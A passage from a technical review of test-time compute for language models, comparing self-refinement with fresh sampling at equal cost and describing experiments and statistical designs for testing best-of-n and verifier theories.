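| Revision without feedback | A second look was enough |
| Revision with uninformative feedback, such as "this is wrong" | The content of the feedback did not matter |
| Stopping without knowledge of the right answer | The loop had information that users lack |
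| Equally complete instructions in the first prompt | The feedback prompt explained the task better |

### Self-Refine's own controls

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested how much feedback matters by making it generic or removing it. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it sped up programs, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

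They also compared one refined answer with four fresh ones from ChatGPT, and people preferred the refined answer to all four. This is a demanding test, because the refined answer has to beat even the one a good selector would pick. But refinement could use more model calls, since four rounds of feedback and revision take up to nine, while four fresh answers take four.

One of the largest gains from refinement came on a task in which the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback identified the missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, added an explicit instruction to the first prompt to use every word. The model then included 81.8% of the words in a single call, compared with 67.0% after seven calls in the original experiment. Refining those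 answers lowered the figure to 75.1%.

### Stopping at the correct answer

Some early experiments compared each answer with the correct one and ended the refinement loop as soon as they matched. This builds a perfect verifier into the method. Huang, Chen and colleagues found this practice in the evaluations of RCI and Reflexion.

They then ran up to two rounds of feedback and revision, with and without the correct labels. The test covered grade-school mathematics, CommonSenseQA (which is multiple choice) and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts).

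| Model and benchmark | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain became a loss without the labels. Random guessing could produce most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that picked untried options at random would correct half its errors within two revisions if the loop stopped at the right answer. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

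Correct labels do not guarantee a large gain either. Self-Refine's gain of about 5% with such labels, mentioned earlier, was for GPT-3.5. ChatGPT gained 1.4 points, and GPT-4 gained less than one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also compared majority voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's solutions, using the same number of answers for both. With nine answers, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2%.

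### A model trained to revise

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a model to correct itself because prompting models to do so had worked poorly. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers whose text resembled the right answer, so that the model would learn to edit mistakes rather than ignore them.

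The base model was a version of PaLM 2, tested on 500 MATH problems. The trained model still turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a majority vote chose an answer from the whole sequence instead of always taking the last revision. The same selector chose from the parallel samples. With either selector, revising in sequence did slightly better than sampling in parallel when both produced the same number of answers.

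The best division between revisions and new draws depended on the problem's difficulty. With 128 answers per problem, accuracy on easy problems was highest with revision alone, while accuracy on harder ones was highest with several separate sequences of revisions. This fits the idea that revision improves an answer that is nearly right, while new draws find different approaches. When Snell and colleagues chose the division by difficulty, 64 answers could do better than best-of-256.

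That fourfold reduction in compute doesn't include the 2,048 samples per problem that Snell and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. They also counted answers rather than tokens, which leaves out the compute a revision uses to read up to four earlier answers.

### Models that already revise while they think

Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain often includes checks and corrections, so a single sample already contains some refinement, and an external refinement loop adds more.

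Refinement can also lower accuracy. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition mathematics. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, but fell for two reasoning models, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a third of its wrong answers but changed 45% of its right ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 85% to 52%.

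Revision worked better when the model first wrote an abstract description of the task and its constraints. Average accuracy then rose to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. These gains are relative to the first attempt, so they do not show that the method beats drawing new samples with the same compute.

Two studies compared revision with parallel sampling. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) used QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of generated tokens, parallel sampling raised pass@n much more than repeated revision did. Because pass@n involves no selector, a better voting rule can't explain this result. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found parallel sampling better on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. In its sequential runs, the prompt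 "Please re-answer" worked better than one that asked the model to find and fix its mistakes.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite, that revision beats parallel sampling at matched compute. But its method combines the answers in a sequence with a vote weighted by confidence, whereas parallel sampling usually uses a plain majority vote. Attributing the advantage to revision requires a comparison in which the parallel samples get the same weighted vote.

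### Equal tokens and no outside feedback

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted the tokens each method generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared each method with majority voting using the same number of tokens. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. None of the methods had access to the correct answers.

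To get the cost curve for voting, Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and repeatedly took random subsets of different sizes. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved the model inspecting its own output. Only two of these ten differences remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests, but methods with self-inspection scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. For the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

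Voting combines all the answers, while Self-Refine returns the last revision, so the experiment compares whole methods and does not isolate the effect of seeing an earlier answer. Another of Mirzaei's tests isolates selection by comparing having the model pick the best of eight answers with taking the most common of the same eight. Taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks for the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, and those smaller gaps could be due to chance.

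A refinement method can also score well by leaving its first answers unchanged. In Reflexion, the model reflects and tries again only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model tested judged every answer correct, so it never retried. *ATLAS* (2026) similarly found that Self-Refine stopped after one feedback call on most questions. Comparisons should therefore report how often the model revised its answers.

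### Fresh draws against real test results

Programs allow a stronger form of refinement, because running them gives feedback that the model did not write. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this on the 378 programming tasks of MBPP+. Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote a program for each task and, if it failed, retried up to eight times under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

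| What the prompt contains on a retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks at the first attempt. Retries with test output raised this by 12.2 points, while fresh draws, in which the model saw only the task, raised it by 18.3. Seeing the failed program worsened results for the two smaller models. For the largest, the differences between fresh draws and the other conditions were not statistically significant. Test output was never significantly better than a bare notice of failure.

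Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Between 33% and 68% of retries that included the failed program nearly reproduced it, compared with 2% to 14% of new samples. Asking for a diagnosis weakened the effect but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as drawing a new sample.

The budget in this experiment is measured in attempts, not tokens. Matching tokens instead would help fresh draws, which used the fewest tokens. Every condition also stops once a program passes the tests used for scoring, so all four have a perfect verifier. This raises their success rates but does not favour any of them. The test output also quotes inputs from the scoring tests, which should have helped the conditions that lost.

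*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small code models, found more value in the content of feedback. Seeing the code alone hurt the models' performance. Adding facts from running the program offset that harm, but refinement still did no better than drawing the same number of fresh samples.

Larger models may make better use of errors, but the evidence is less controlled. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five repair attempts with five independent samples for four models from 2024 and 2025. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but which method was more accurate depended on the model. The repairs used a temperature of 0 and the independent samples used 0.8, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of repair from that of temperature. Drawing samples one at a time and stopping at the first success would also save tokens.

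### Text that stops changing

Essays and abstracts have no test suite, so it is tempting to treat a stable text as a finished one. In the July 2026 study *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised each of 50 abstracts ten times. The measure of change was the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer version. At the default temperature, average change followed this curve closely:

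0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The amount of change above a small floor fell by about 60% with each round of revision. At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average, and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract eventually came back from a revision unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

The prompt encouraged this by instructing the model to leave optimal sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. The fixed points were also not fully stable, since four of the 50 abstracts changed again in the last round, although all had earlier come back unchanged. That could not happen with truly deterministic decoding.

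Progressively smaller edits do not show that a text is improving, and even a tiny edit can introduce a serious error. In a 1,500-character abstract, changing an accuracy from 93% to 39% alters 0.13% of the text, far below the study's 2% threshold for a stable text.

The only evidence about quality is a separate test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the tenth revision every time and found no loss of meaning. That suggests the style improved, though one model's judgment is weak evidence, as the experiment with essays and an in-loop judge showed. The test also didn't show whether successive revisions help more than new samples. A further test could compare the tenth revision with the best of ten independent revisions of the original abstract.

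### When revision is worth its cost

Revision most clearly beats drawing new samples when an answer is nearly right and the feedback locates the error. Suppose a program has ten parts, and the model writes each correctly with probability 80%, independently of the others. A new program is entirely correct 11% of the time, and at least one of two new programs is correct 20% of the time. If feedback identifies the faulty parts and the model rewrites only those, one revision raises the chance of a correct program to 66%. The advantage disappears if the whole approach is wrong, because local edits then preserve the mistake. Verma's results fit this distinction. Across six model configurations, seeing a failed program did less harm when first attempts were better. The harm fell from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 for the strongest.

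Feedback also has to contain something the model can use. When Madaan and colleagues examined 35 Self-Refine failures, they blamed poor feedback for 94% and faulty revision for only 6%. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) measured the effect of better feedback over ten rounds on competition mathematics problems. Llama-8B reached 24.6% with a generic request to retry, 20.7% with its own feedback and 51.8% with feedback from Gemma4-26B. But Gemma4-26B reached 67.2% with its own feedback, so a user who can run it would do better to let it solve the problems itself.

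Some newer models in the same study benefited from their own feedback. Qwen3.5-9B reached 62.9% with its own feedback and 34.4% with generic retries. This shows that the feedback improved refinement, but not that refinement beat drawing new samples. The model's first attempts were right about 10% of the time. If every problem had that success rate, ten independent samples would include a right answer about 65% of the time, although finding it would require a perfect checker.

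Drawing new samples is better than refinement when answers can be checked or compared by majority vote, feedback is vague, and first attempts fail because they take a wrong approach. If nearly all first answers are right and nothing reliably identifies the wrong ones, revision can fix only a few answers and could spoil many. Drawing more samples and taking a majority vote is then safer, though one answer may be enough if the model is already right 95% of the time.

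## Which measurements would tell rival theories apart?

Controls that use equal compute can show whether refinement helps more than drawing new samples. Other disputes also need measurements for which the rival theories predict different results. Many published curves don't help, because theories with very different assumptions fit them equally well.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Aouad and colleagues predicted that the largest gain from best-of-n grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. For their smallest reward model, this curve fitted the measured gains with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. But plain log M, which their theory does not predict, had an R² of 0.990, and a paired test found no difference between the two fits.

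Over the experiment's range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, log M and √log M have nearly the same shape. If we scale the two curves to start and end at the same values, the largest gap, near 10,000 comparisons, is about 4% of the total rise. Even if the measured gains had followed √log M exactly, a fit to log M would still have had an R² of about 0.998 at the ten training sizes.

The theory's formula can also be adjusted, because its upper limit depends on log(1 + 2pM), where p is the unmeasured share of answers that suit a prompt. At 10,000 comparisons, log M has completed 45% of its rise, √log M has completed 49%, and the theory's formula with p = 1% has completed 52%. The choice of p therefore matters almost as much as the choice between log M and √log M.

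The fits did exclude some alternatives. Growth proportional to M had an R² of 0.571, and growth proportional to √M had 0.803. For the two larger reward models, trained on noiseless preferences, √log M also fitted better than log M in paired tests. With noisy preferences and the smallest model, log M fitted slightly better. The evidence is therefore strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but modest for √log M in particular. The evidence for Gaussian rewards is weaker still, since the measured rewards were skewed.

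A sharper test of the same data would fit both curves to the results up to 10,000 comparisons, then use them to predict the gain at 300,000. If √log M is right, the log M curve will overshoot by about 9% of the total rise, more than twice the largest gap between the curves when both are fitted at the ends.

### Why a result better than the bound refutes nothing

A worst-case theorem limits how badly a method can do on any problem that meets its conditions. In the earlier example with a coverage coefficient of 10 and a reward-model error of 0.01, the regret bound for best-of-440 was 0.31. Measured regrets of 0.05 and 0.30 would both be consistent with this bound.

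A regret of 0.40 would be more informative but would not disprove the theorem. It would mean that the true constants are larger than one, or that the reward model's error on these answers is larger than estimated. Lower bounds are equally hard to test on a benchmark. They show that every method has at least a certain regret on some problem, but the benchmark may not contain such a problem.

A worst-case formula can become a prediction if researchers replace its worst-case quantities with measured ones and fix its constants. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, did this for the number of answers needed to measure a best-of-n curve to a given precision. One term in their formula depends on how often the selected answer changes between right and wrong when someone repeats best-of-n on the same question. They compared two versions of the formula across 1,085 settings:

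- With the measured variation, added up along the curve, the median error was 4.7%.
- With the largest variation at any n applied to the whole curve, the median error was 18.1%.

Both versions had fitted constants. The theorem alone gives only the rate at which the number of answers needed grows. For one of the studies, the theorem's three terms add up to about 4,800 answers, while the measurement took 79,133.

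### Outcomes that separate the rivals

The table lists a measurement for each dispute. An outcome rules out a claim only for the system and problems in the test.

| Rival claims | What to measure | What each outcome rules out | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate, or mixed difficulty | Success on each problem in fresh batches | Rates that differ by more than chance rule out one shared rate; equal rates rule out mixed difficulty | Yes. On MATH, one shared rate gives a pass@10 of 96%, and the measured rates give 61% |
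| Perfect or fallible verifier | True success at large n | A plateau below pass@n rules out a perfect verifier; growth up to pass@n rules out a low precision ceiling | Yes, in the forecasts by Iyengar described below |
| Squared or pairwise error sets the best n | The best n when only one of the two errors changes | If the best n moves, the error that stayed fixed cannot determine it alone | Tests on right-or-wrong mathematics answers cannot settle it, because the dispute concerns graded rewards |
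| Gaussian or structured error | Gain at large n, given the measured correlation | A gain below the correlation's share rules out the Gaussian model; a constant share counts against structured errors | Yes, mostly on synthetic programs. Reddy M and Karmakar found 0.32 where the correlation was 0.50 |
| Fixed or changing correction rates | Both rates in every round | A steady fall in the repair rate rules out fixed rates; steady rates rule out large changes | In part. One DeepSeek model repaired 20% of its errors in round one and almost none later |
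| Refinement or new draws | Success at equal cost with the same selector | Equal success rules out a benefit from earlier answers; higher success for refinement rules out equivalence with new draws | Yes, for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei and Verma found no reliable advantage for refinement |

Per-problem curves can also hide dependence between draws, because the standard estimator of pass@n ignores the order of the answers. To test for dependence, researchers can keep the order, cut the answers into blocks, and count the blocks that contain a right answer. Suppose a problem has a 2% success rate and each block has 50 answers. If the draws are independent, about 64% of blocks contain a right answer. In Levi's rival model, where later draws add less and less, about 9% do for κ = 1, because the successes cluster in a few blocks.

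For squared and pairwise error, the answer depends on how success is defined. In the earlier example, the reward model swaps the best 1% of answers, worth 100, with the next 1%, worth 1. If the other rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average true reward peaks at about 26 near n = 70 and falls to about 18 by n = 150, while the win rate peaks near n = 150. Lowering the top reward from 100 to 1.01 leaves the pairwise error and all win rates unchanged, but moves the best n for average reward to about 140.

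Researchers could make the same change with real programs by scoring them once by the seconds they save and once by their rank. They would also need to make the reverse change, such as by scrambling the order of nearly equal programs, which raises pairwise error but hardly affects squared error. They could then check which error, estimated from a small sample, better predicts the best n for each goal.

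A test of the Gaussian model should compare gains over a single draw, not total rewards, because in that model only the ratio of the gains stays constant as n grows. Reddy M and Karmakar divided the average true reward of the selected answer by what a perfect evaluator would achieve. For a weaker language-model judge on HumanEval, this ratio fell from 0.889 at n = 2 to 0.750 at n = 32. That fall is consistent with the Gaussian model, which gives 0.89 and 0.75 if a single draw's average reward is two standard deviations above zero and the correlation is 0.5.

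A second round of revision can be enough to tell theories of correction rates apart. In the invented dataset with hopeless questions, 750 of 1,000 answers are still wrong after one revision. The fixed-rate theory predicts about 188 repairs in the next round, while the true average is 125. Chance variation is only about 12 repairs. A low count would rule out a single fixed repair rate for the whole dataset, but it would not show whether the rates change on individual questions. Researchers would need many runs on each question to find that out.

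### Forecasts beyond the pilot sample

Iyengar tested theories by forecasting results at larger n from a small pilot sample. For most tasks the pilot had 8 to 64 labelled answers per problem. From these he estimated how difficulty varies and how often the verifier errs, and put the estimates into the success formula. He compared its forecasts with those of a power law fitted to the pilot's success rates. He measured success at larger n on answers that neither method had used.

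The table gives the average error in percentage points over all n beyond the pilot, not just at the largest n.

| What the methods forecast | Largest n | Success formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Success on CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success on HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
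| Success on SWE-bench Verified, judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified, highest judge score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Pass@n on MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Pass@n across 175 SWE-bench systems | 25 to 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The formula was significantly better in the first four rows. The power law was significantly better for selection by highest score, and slightly better for pass@n on MATH and CodeContests. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

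The largest gap in the first four rows, 1.9 against 7.6 points, comes from a test with real correctness labels but a simulated verifier. Iyengar simulated the verifier using the formula's own assumptions, with a true-positive rate of 90% and an average false-positive rate of 10%. The result therefore shows that 32 answers per problem are enough to estimate the formula's parameters, but not that real verifiers follow the formula.

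The tests with real verifiers address that second question. On SWE-bench Verified, with a judge that accepts or rejects patches, the formula reduced the error by 4 points. On the two programming benchmarks with real test suites, it reduced the error by only 0.6 and 0.4 points. The small difference on CodeContests is unsurprising because its public tests rarely accept wrong programs, so false acceptances have little effect on the curve.

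Iyengar also used different versions of the formula in different rows. Some rows use a version that assumes the verifier is equally reliable on all problems, and others use one that lets its reliability vary. When an automatic rule chose between the two versions using only the pilot, the errors were 2.4 points on CodeContests, 1.7 on HumanEval and 3.5 on SWE-bench with a threshold. All three are still below the errors of the power law.

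These results support the claim that a verifier's false positives limit success. A second comparison supports it more directly. In that comparison, the predictions of a power law fitted to pass@n, which in effect assumes a perfect verifier, differed from the measured success with real verifiers by 6 to 24 points.

The results do not show that the formula's account of difficulty forecasts pass@n better than a simple curve does. Mixed difficulty itself is well supported. In the experiment with 175 systems, using a single average success rate gave errors of 7.5 to 11 points, far above those of either method in the table. The power law's good forecasts do not count against theories of mixed difficulty, because those theories also predict a power law under certain conditions.

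Selection by highest score may have given a weak result because a small pilot contains few of the highest-scoring answers, which decide success at large n. Using six attempts per issue, the formula overestimated success at n = 16 by 2.4 points. When Iyengar replaced the observed distribution of scores with a Gaussian, the formula underestimated success by 7.4 points. Only the assumed shape of the distribution changed, so the comparison tests that assumption directly.

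### A test that a theory could fail

A sound test has six steps:

1. **Find where the predictions differ.** Suppose the solve rate is 5%, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. At n = 8, ignoring the false positives changes predicted success from 30% to 31%. At n = 100, it changes the prediction from 82% to 99%. The larger n is far more informative.
2. **Measure the parameters at small n or in one round.** They must come from the system under test. When Iyengar used the oldest SWE-bench systems as a small pilot, every method badly underestimated the success of the later, stronger ones.
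3. **Fix the prediction in advance.** Researchers should also write down which result would count as a failure and how they will handle ties and missing answers.
4. **Collect new results at large n or in later rounds.** Redrawing from a small stored pool can create an artificial plateau. With 100 stored answers per question, best-of-256 includes the pool's top answer 92% of the time, so larger values of n can hardly find anything better.
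5. **Change one assumption at a time.** For example, replace the verifier but keep the same answers, or show the model its earlier answer but keep the same selector and compute.
6. **Compare the theory with a simple fitted curve.** A mechanism that forecasts no better than the curve may still be right, but the test has given no reason to prefer it.

Reddy M and Karmakar followed much of this procedure. They fixed ten hypotheses before running a large set of experiments, mostly on synthetic programs. Three failed, including the claim that correlation determines the gain outside the Gaussian model.

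One criterion for detecting a decline turned out to be invalid because it compared the result at the largest n with the highest result at any of 13 values of n. If the true curve is flat and the 13 measurements have independent noise of equal size, the last measurement will be below the highest one 92% of the time. The criterion could therefore find a decline even in a rising curve. The programs selected by the evaluator in question kept getting better up to n = 4,096. A valid test compares the results at two values of n chosen beforehand, or finds the apparent peak on some problems and checks for a decline after it on others.

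They also ran an experiment that isolates the assumption of a fixed evaluator. Four training runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and differed only in the reward:

| Reward during training | Final share of the reward from real tests |
|---|---|
| Reward model that never changes | 0.063 |
| Reward model updated with a judge's labels | 0.288 |
| Reward model updated with test results | 0.397 |
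| Real tests on every program | 0.460 |

The first condition left the reward model fixed, and the second updated only the reward model, using a judge's labels, so the difference between their results measures the effect of that update. The second and third conditions differ only in the source of the labels. The published results come from one random seed, so they do not show how much these differences vary between runs.

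Reddy M and Karmakar also tested a warning signal in the same experiment. They predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the reward model's errors on a checked sample and how far it overrated the model's programs, but found only 0.06.

They predict that, in future tests, a judge's share of a perfect evaluator's value will fall by at least 0.10 between n = 2 and n = 256 on tasks that the judge solves 30% to 70% of the time. They count a fall of 0.05 or less as a refutation, so the criterion still needs a rule for falls between 0.05 and 0.10. The test would also be more informative if it used gains instead of total rewards, because total rewards can produce the predicted fall even under the Gaussian model.

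### How many answers and labels does a whole curve need?

Choosing the best n after seeing the curve requires more evidence than estimating success at one n chosen beforehand, because some of the curve's 64 points are likely to look good by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore require a band that contains the whole true curve with 95% probability. In their main study, the band extends at most 1/32, or about 3 percentage points, on either side of its centre.

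The study used gpt-6-luna on 100 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, with n up to 64. One run of 64 answers per question takes 6,400 answers and gives an unbiased estimate of every point. To guarantee the band, a standard fixed-sample design needs 192,000 answers, while Sarkar and Baichoo's paired audit needed 79,133.

The audit saves answers by returning to the same questions. Across 185 sets of stored, scored answers to questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, about three quarters of the variation in correctness at n = 64 typically came from differences between questions. If the benchmark is a fixed list, visiting every question equally often removes this source of uncertainty. The audit works as follows:

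1. Make two independent best-of-n runs on every question.
2. Count how often the two selected answers differ in correctness. On a question where best-of-n succeeds with probability q, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the variance of a single result.
3. Use these counts to narrow the band at each n.
4. Repeat with new runs, but only up to the largest n at which the band is still too wide.

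Labels are judgments of whether an answer is right. Averages over three repetitions show that the number of labels needed depends on the curve and the method.

| Curve and method | Answers | Labels | Different answers graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, paired audit | 79,133 | 6,160 | 256 |
| Pass@n, paired audit | 60,467 | 5,943 | 285 |
| Pass@n, average over all subsets | 49,067 | 49,067 | 385 |
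| Majority voting, average over random subsets | 49,067 | 49,067 | 385 |

Best-of-n needs few labels because the selected answer changes only when a new one has the highest score so far. If no scores tie, the jth answer has the highest score so far with probability 1/j. A run of 64 answers therefore needs 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 labels on average, or about 4.7. As the largest n increases, the number of answers grows in proportion to it, while the number of labels grows roughly logarithmically. If an answer and a label cost about the same, generating answers is then the main expense.

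Labels become the main expense when each one costs more than about 13 answers, because the paired audit used about 13 answers per label. The audit's answers cost $1.91, but at a dollar per expert label, grading would cost $6,160. On multiple-choice questions, one grade can cover every repeat of an answer, which reduces the grading cost to $256. Long proofs are rarely identical, so a developer grading them cannot count on such savings.

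A shortage of labels can also limit precision. For a single question, Sarkar and Baichoo calculate when the number of labels, rather than the number of answers, limits how small the average squared error can be. Their result holds for a very large maximum n. As a rough guide, it implies that labels are the limit when there is less than about one for every 45 answers for n up to 64, or one for every 435 for n up to 1,024.

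Sarkar and Baichoo also forecast how many answers the audit would need. They fitted a formula to earlier data and fixed its coefficients before generating any of the new answers. The formula predicted 78,656 answers, within 0.6% of the actual number. One input, the variation within questions, came from a separate set of 409,448 new answers. Uncertainty in that input alone gave a range of about 69,000 to 89,000, so the near-exact match was partly luck.

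The bands were narrow enough to distinguish a perfect evaluator from a weak one. With a perfect evaluator, best-of-n accuracy would equal pass@n. Pass@n rose from 73.6% to 96.0% at n = 64, while best-of-n, using the model's own average log-probability as the score, rose only to 76.7%. In every repetition, the bands put pass@64 at least 12.5 percentage points above best-of-64.

None of the 217 sets of scored answers had a curve that ended more than 1/32 below its highest value by n = 64. This counts against a general claim that best-of-n loses accuracy after a few dozen draws, but not against declines at larger n or with other reward models. Gui, Shao and colleagues found larger declines on Python problems by n = 32.

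These guarantees cover only the listed questions. To extend a band to the population the questions came from, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin that depends on the number of questions. For 100 questions and n up to 64, the margin is about 20 percentage points on each side at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 4,000 questions, however many answers each one receives. A test on a short benchmark can therefore determine which theory fits that benchmark without determining which fits other problems.

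Refinement runs need a different calculation because each answer depends on earlier ones, so five answers from the same run cannot count as five independent observations. Sarkar and Baichoo show that valid bands are still possible if the complete runs are independent and follow one fixed procedure. With about 2,700 such runs, a standard bound gives a 95% band of ±3 percentage points for accuracy after each of five rounds.
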